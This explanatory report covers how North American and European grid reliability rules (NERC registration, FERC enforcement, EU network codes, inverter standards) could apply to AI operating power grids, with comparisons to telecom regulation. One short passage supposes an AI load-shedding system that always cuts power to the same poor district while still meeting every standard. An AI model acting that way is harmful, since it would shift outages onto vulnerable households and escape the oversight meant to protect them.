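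A grid operator therefore couldn't replace its control-room staff with an AI. But companies prove compliance with lists of positions, certificates and work schedules, which don't show how much the staff decide for themselves. An AI could probably issue most of the commands while a certified person watched, without changing any of these records. On the afternoon of a huge blackout in 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working, and its staff didn't realise for over an hour. Investigators recommended training staff to recognise "abnormal automation system activity", according to a later rulemaking on training by FERC, the federal energy regulator.

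The register is less helpful for deciding whose interests should come first. In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power stations across Texas, and ERCOT ordered local utilities to cut demand. The utilities chose which circuits to disconnect. More than 4.5 million homes lost power, some for days, while homes that shared a circuit with a hospital often kept theirs. An AI that always cut off the same poor district could meet every reliability standard, so NERC's auditors would have no reason to object, though state regulators might. A scheduler can likewise comply with 3GPP's specifications while giving poor service to phones at the edge of the cell.

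### How a standard becomes a fine

In August 2003, several power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and disconnected. Over the next 13 minutes, failures spread across the region and cut off about 50 million people, according to Wiseman and Sullivan, in *Mandatory Reliability Standards and FERC Enforcement Procedures*. NERC's standards were voluntary at the time. FERC's *Reliability Explainer* describes how the blackout led Congress to make them compulsory in 2005. They now go through these steps:

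1. NERC drafts a standard with industry experts, and the industry votes on it.
2. NERC's board adopts the standard and submits it to FERC.
3. FERC approves it or orders changes. For example, FERC (2026) approved a revised security standard in March, effective on 26 May.
4. Six regional bodies carry out audits and spot checks, and investigate disturbances.
5. If a company has broken a standard, NERC can impose a penalty. FERC can approve it, change it or send it back, as FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region* explains.

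The maximum fine is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. Actual fines can be far lower because the law requires them to reflect how serious the violation was and what the company did to fix it. RTO Insider's *NERC Hits SPP, SRP for $406K in Penalties* (2026) reports penalties totalling $406,000 for a grid operator and an Arizona utility, about a quarter of the one-day maximum for a single violation. A large company could easily afford that, so the audits may do more than the fines to change its behaviour.

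NERC has no standard specifically for AI in real-time operations. It published a white paper on the subject in 2024 and described AI's potential benefits for reliability to the US Energy Department in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, but neither document is binding. Dziho advises utilities to fit AI into NERC's existing standards.

Some of those standards cover AI without mentioning it, because they measure results. For example, each balancing authority has a limit on how far its supply and demand can drift apart. The limit varies with the grid's frequency, and the authority mustn't exceed it for more than 30 minutes in a row. If an AI scheduled power badly enough to break the 30-minute rule, the balancing authority would be in violation, whether or not anyone could explain the AI's decisions. Unlike most telecom tests, the rule applies to the live grid all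 year.

NERC's security standards are weaker on changes to a model. One standard, CIP-010, requires companies to record the approved configuration of important systems and control any changes. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering anything in that record. A utility that rents a model may never see the change. NERC (2026) also acknowledges that most of the technology used to generate, transmit and balance power now falls outside its stronger security rules.

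### Two years to write a rule for data centres

A recent incident gives an idea of how quickly NERC could respond if AI in control rooms caused trouble. In July 2024, a group of data centres in Virginia suddenly disconnected from the grid. Lauby (2026), in *NERC Large Load Actions*, dates NERC's response from then.

| Date | Step | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | NERC forms a task force | No |
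| September 2025 | NERC issues a Level 2 alert with recommendations | Companies had to reply, not to follow them |
| May 2026 | NERC issues a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind | Companies had to report their response by 3 August |
| May 2026 | NERC publishes a guideline | No |
| July 2026 | FERC orders NERC to submit standards | Yes, for NERC |
| November 2026 | NERC submits its proposal | Not until FERC approves it |

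Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) describes the May alert as only the third Level 3 alert in NERC's history. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), the guideline was also unusual because it addressed equipment manufacturers too. Patel reported the July order in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) and the November submission in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

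NERC therefore took 28 months to get from the first incident to a proposal, even though engineers could see the problem on their instruments. As drafted in October, the standards would apply to computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts (MW) and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC's definition of such a site, reproduced in PJM (2026), includes buildings that train or run AI. The standards would regulate these buildings as customers of the grid, but would not cover AI that helps run the grid.

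### European rules cover one roof at a time

The European Union's electricity network codes are binding in every member country. Grid operators helped draft them, and the European Commission adopted them as regulations. National authorities enforce them, so audits and fines vary by country, and no EU body has quite the same role as NERC.

European rules cover much smaller equipment than NERC's. The 2016 code for generators applies to new units of 800 watts or more, so it covers the solar panels on a single roof. Every unit must stay connected through moderate changes in frequency and have an input that makes it stop producing power within five seconds of an instruction. The code already requires an off switch in millions of small devices, whether or not their software uses AI. It doesn't cover batteries, although the EU's agency for energy regulators recommended in 2023 that it should.

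### Running the grid without the AI

If an AI that gives advice fails, control-room staff can go back to their earlier tools, or telephone power stations and substations. When hackers cut power to customers in Ukraine in 2015, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A company can do this only if it still has enough people who know how.

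Protective relays provide a second defence that doesn't depend on the control room. A relay measures the current and voltage at one place and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if it detects a fault. Other relays cut off blocks of customers if the frequency falls too far. Modern relays contain software, but it follows fixed rules that engineers can test. If a bad command from an AI overloaded a line, the relay would still disconnect it. Relays are an incomplete defence, though, because each one protects only its own piece of the grid. In 2003, relays disconnected one overloaded line after another, which pushed more power onto the lines that remained.

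International safety rules have tended to keep AI out of systems like these. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, has four levels of protection and doesn't recommend AI for the upper three. The reasons include the need for predictable behavior and a design that engineers can verify. The paper argues that this has held back AI that could make infrastructure more efficient, and predicts that EU law will open the way for its use.

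Restarting a grid after a total blackout takes planning because most power stations need electricity to start. The steps are roughly these:

1. A hydroelectric plant or diesel generator starts on its own power.
2. It sends power along a line to a larger power station, which then starts.
3. Engineers reconnect customers in small blocks, because adding too many at once would stop the generators again.
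4. They match the frequencies of neighbouring areas and join them together.

Spain needed about 16 hours to restore its transmission grid after the blackout of April 2025. American and European rules both require tests, at least every three years, of the self-starting generators used to restart a grid. Mobile operators rarely have to prove that they can restart their networks, which depend on power returning to the grid because many base stations have batteries that last only a few hours.

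### Half a million batteries at once

Suppose an aggregator's AI controls 500,000 home batteries in a country where demand is 30,000 MW. One evening, each battery is supplying 5 kW, or 2,500 MW in all, when the aggregator finds a fault in the AI and turns everything off at once.

The frequency then falls at a rate of

f × P / (2E),

where f is the normal frequency, P is the lost power and E is the energy stored in the country's spinning generators. With f at 50 Hz and E at 150,000 megawatt-seconds, the rate is 50 × 2,500 / 300,000, or about 0.42 Hz per second. In much of Europe, relays start cutting off customers at 49 Hz. The frequency would reach that level in 2.4 seconds, or about 2.8 seconds if reserves built up steadily to replace the lost power over ten seconds. Turning off the AI would have caused power cuts.

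The aggregator could instead switch off the batteries in five groups of 500 MW and wait for the reserves to recover each time. If reserves replaced each group's power over ten seconds, the frequency would fall only to about 49.6 Hz. It would be better still to stop the AI and leave the batteries running, which requires separate off switches for the AI and the batteries. Each battery could then follow a fixed schedule, or a simple rule stored in the inverter that adjusts its output according to the frequency.

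A sudden loss of demand is also dangerous because it raises the grid's frequency. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Virginia that were using 3.8 gigawatts disconnected, the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. PJM responded by considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*).

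Sometimes a standard creates the danger. Germany once required small solar installations to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, which was sensible when there were few of them. By 2011, the country had over 20,000 MW of solar capacity, much of it with this setting, while the European grid held reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. A small rise in frequency on a sunny day could have caused a blackout. From 2012, Germany had more than 300,000 installations modified so that they wouldn't all disconnect at once.

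### Where the register stops

NERC has been extending its register to smaller plants. Since May 2026, the register has covered inverter-based plants with a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW) that connect at 60 kilovolts or more, the threshold given in MRO's *Closing a 16 Percent Gap in Grid Oversight*. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC and its regional bodies have processed the registration of every company they identified as having such a plant. Several standards became enforceable for these companies on 15 May, according to Graftaas's *Upcoming Category 2 IBR Compliance Requirements*.

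The aggregator's batteries in the example could supply as much power as 125 plants of the minimum size, but none of them would be on the register. Each is far too small, and connects to local wires that Congress left outside NERC's authority. Responsibility for one home battery might be divided like this:

| Party | What it controls | On NERC's register for this battery? |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | Whether to join the aggregator's scheme | No |
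| Installer | The initial settings | No |
| Manufacturer | The inverter's software and updates | No |
| Aggregator | When the battery charges and discharges | No |
| Distributor | The connection to the local grid | Perhaps, but for its own duties |
| Grid operator | The reserves that cover a sudden loss | Yes, but for the wider grid |

No single company is responsible for the whole, as with the two-sided model in a mobile network. NERC (2008) found a related problem with companies that supplied electricity to groups of retail customers. These companies and the distributors might have no clear agreement on who had to comply with NERC's standards. NERC asked the distributors to comply in good faith until the parties reached an agreement.

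In the United States, the main technical rules for small devices come from IEEE 1547, a connection standard that a state or distributor can make compulsory. The 2018 version specifies how an inverter should respond to changes in voltage and frequency, and includes a command that makes the inverter stop supplying the grid within two seconds. After an outage, devices must return gradually or after random delays, so that they don't all come back at once. But the standard doesn't specify who may send commands to a device or limit how many devices one company can control.

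### Who else can reach the inverter?

Manufacturers commonly keep remote access to the inverters they sell and use it to fix faults, which is cheaper than sending a technician. Many of the largest manufacturers are Chinese. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. Its sources were anonymous and didn't say how many inverters or which companies were involved. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a distortion of China's infrastructure achievements.

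Some governments have acted without proof of sabotage. In November 2024, Lithuania passed a law to stop Chinese suppliers from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Its supporters can argue that a hostile government could order a manufacturer to switch off its inverters during a crisis, and that the 2,500 MW example shows how much damage this might do. This would require no hacking because the manufacturer already has access.

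But restricting manufacturers by nationality would leave much of the problem unsolved. A 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for SolarPower Europe, an industry association, found that an attack on 3,000 MW of capacity could seriously affect Europe's grid. More than a dozen manufacturers, including Western ones, had each installed far more than that. A faulty update or a stolen password could be as damaging as a hostile order. Blocking remote access would also make it harder to repair security flaws. European manufacturers who support restrictions would gain customers if they were adopted.

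A limit inside each inverter would help regardless of who sent the command. If each inverter could change its output by no more than 10% of capacity a minute, except when its own sensors detected a fault, turning off 2,500 MW would take ten minutes. That would give the grid operator time to bring in reserves. But the manufacturer could remove the limit with an update, so someone else would need to approve updates to that part of the software.

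### What telecom could copy

Telecom regulators could copy the register fairly easily, since it also works where companies compete. NERC's register includes competing generating companies. A regulator could require each operator to name who is responsible for each function that AI controls, as a condition of its licence to use radio spectrum. To avoid the gap in the grid's register, the list should include vendors that can change a model remotely, however small each device is.

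Standards based on live results would also work well for mobile networks. For example, operators might have to give 95% of connected phones at least 2 Mbit/s in the busy hour, and to report results for visitors separately. The regulator wouldn't need to know whether a formula or a trained model shared out the airtime. Regular restart tests and random delays before reconnecting would also suit mobile networks, given how many phones tried to register at once after the AT&T outage. A simple protective layer that keeps working when the AI stops would suit them as well.

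The grid's single coordinator would be harder for telecom to copy. One balancing authority is responsible for each area, and a reliability coordinator can order companies to act one after another. Mobile operators usually cover the same area with separate networks, and nobody runs all of them. Making competitors withdraw a faulty model one at a time would probably require a new law.

Spare capacity is also easier to pay for in a monopoly. A regulated utility can usually recover the cost of approved reserves from its customers, who can't switch to another company's wires. A mobile operator that bought equipment to run for an evening without AI would have higher costs than a rival that didn't, so a rule on spare capacity would have to apply to every operator.

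Power companies also had a stronger reason to accept compulsory standards, because overgrown trees touching one company's lines could black out its neighbours. Mobile networks are less closely connected, so a failure at one operator often leaves its rivals working. That would change if several operators depended on the same AI model, which would greatly strengthen the case for a coordinator with authority over all of them.
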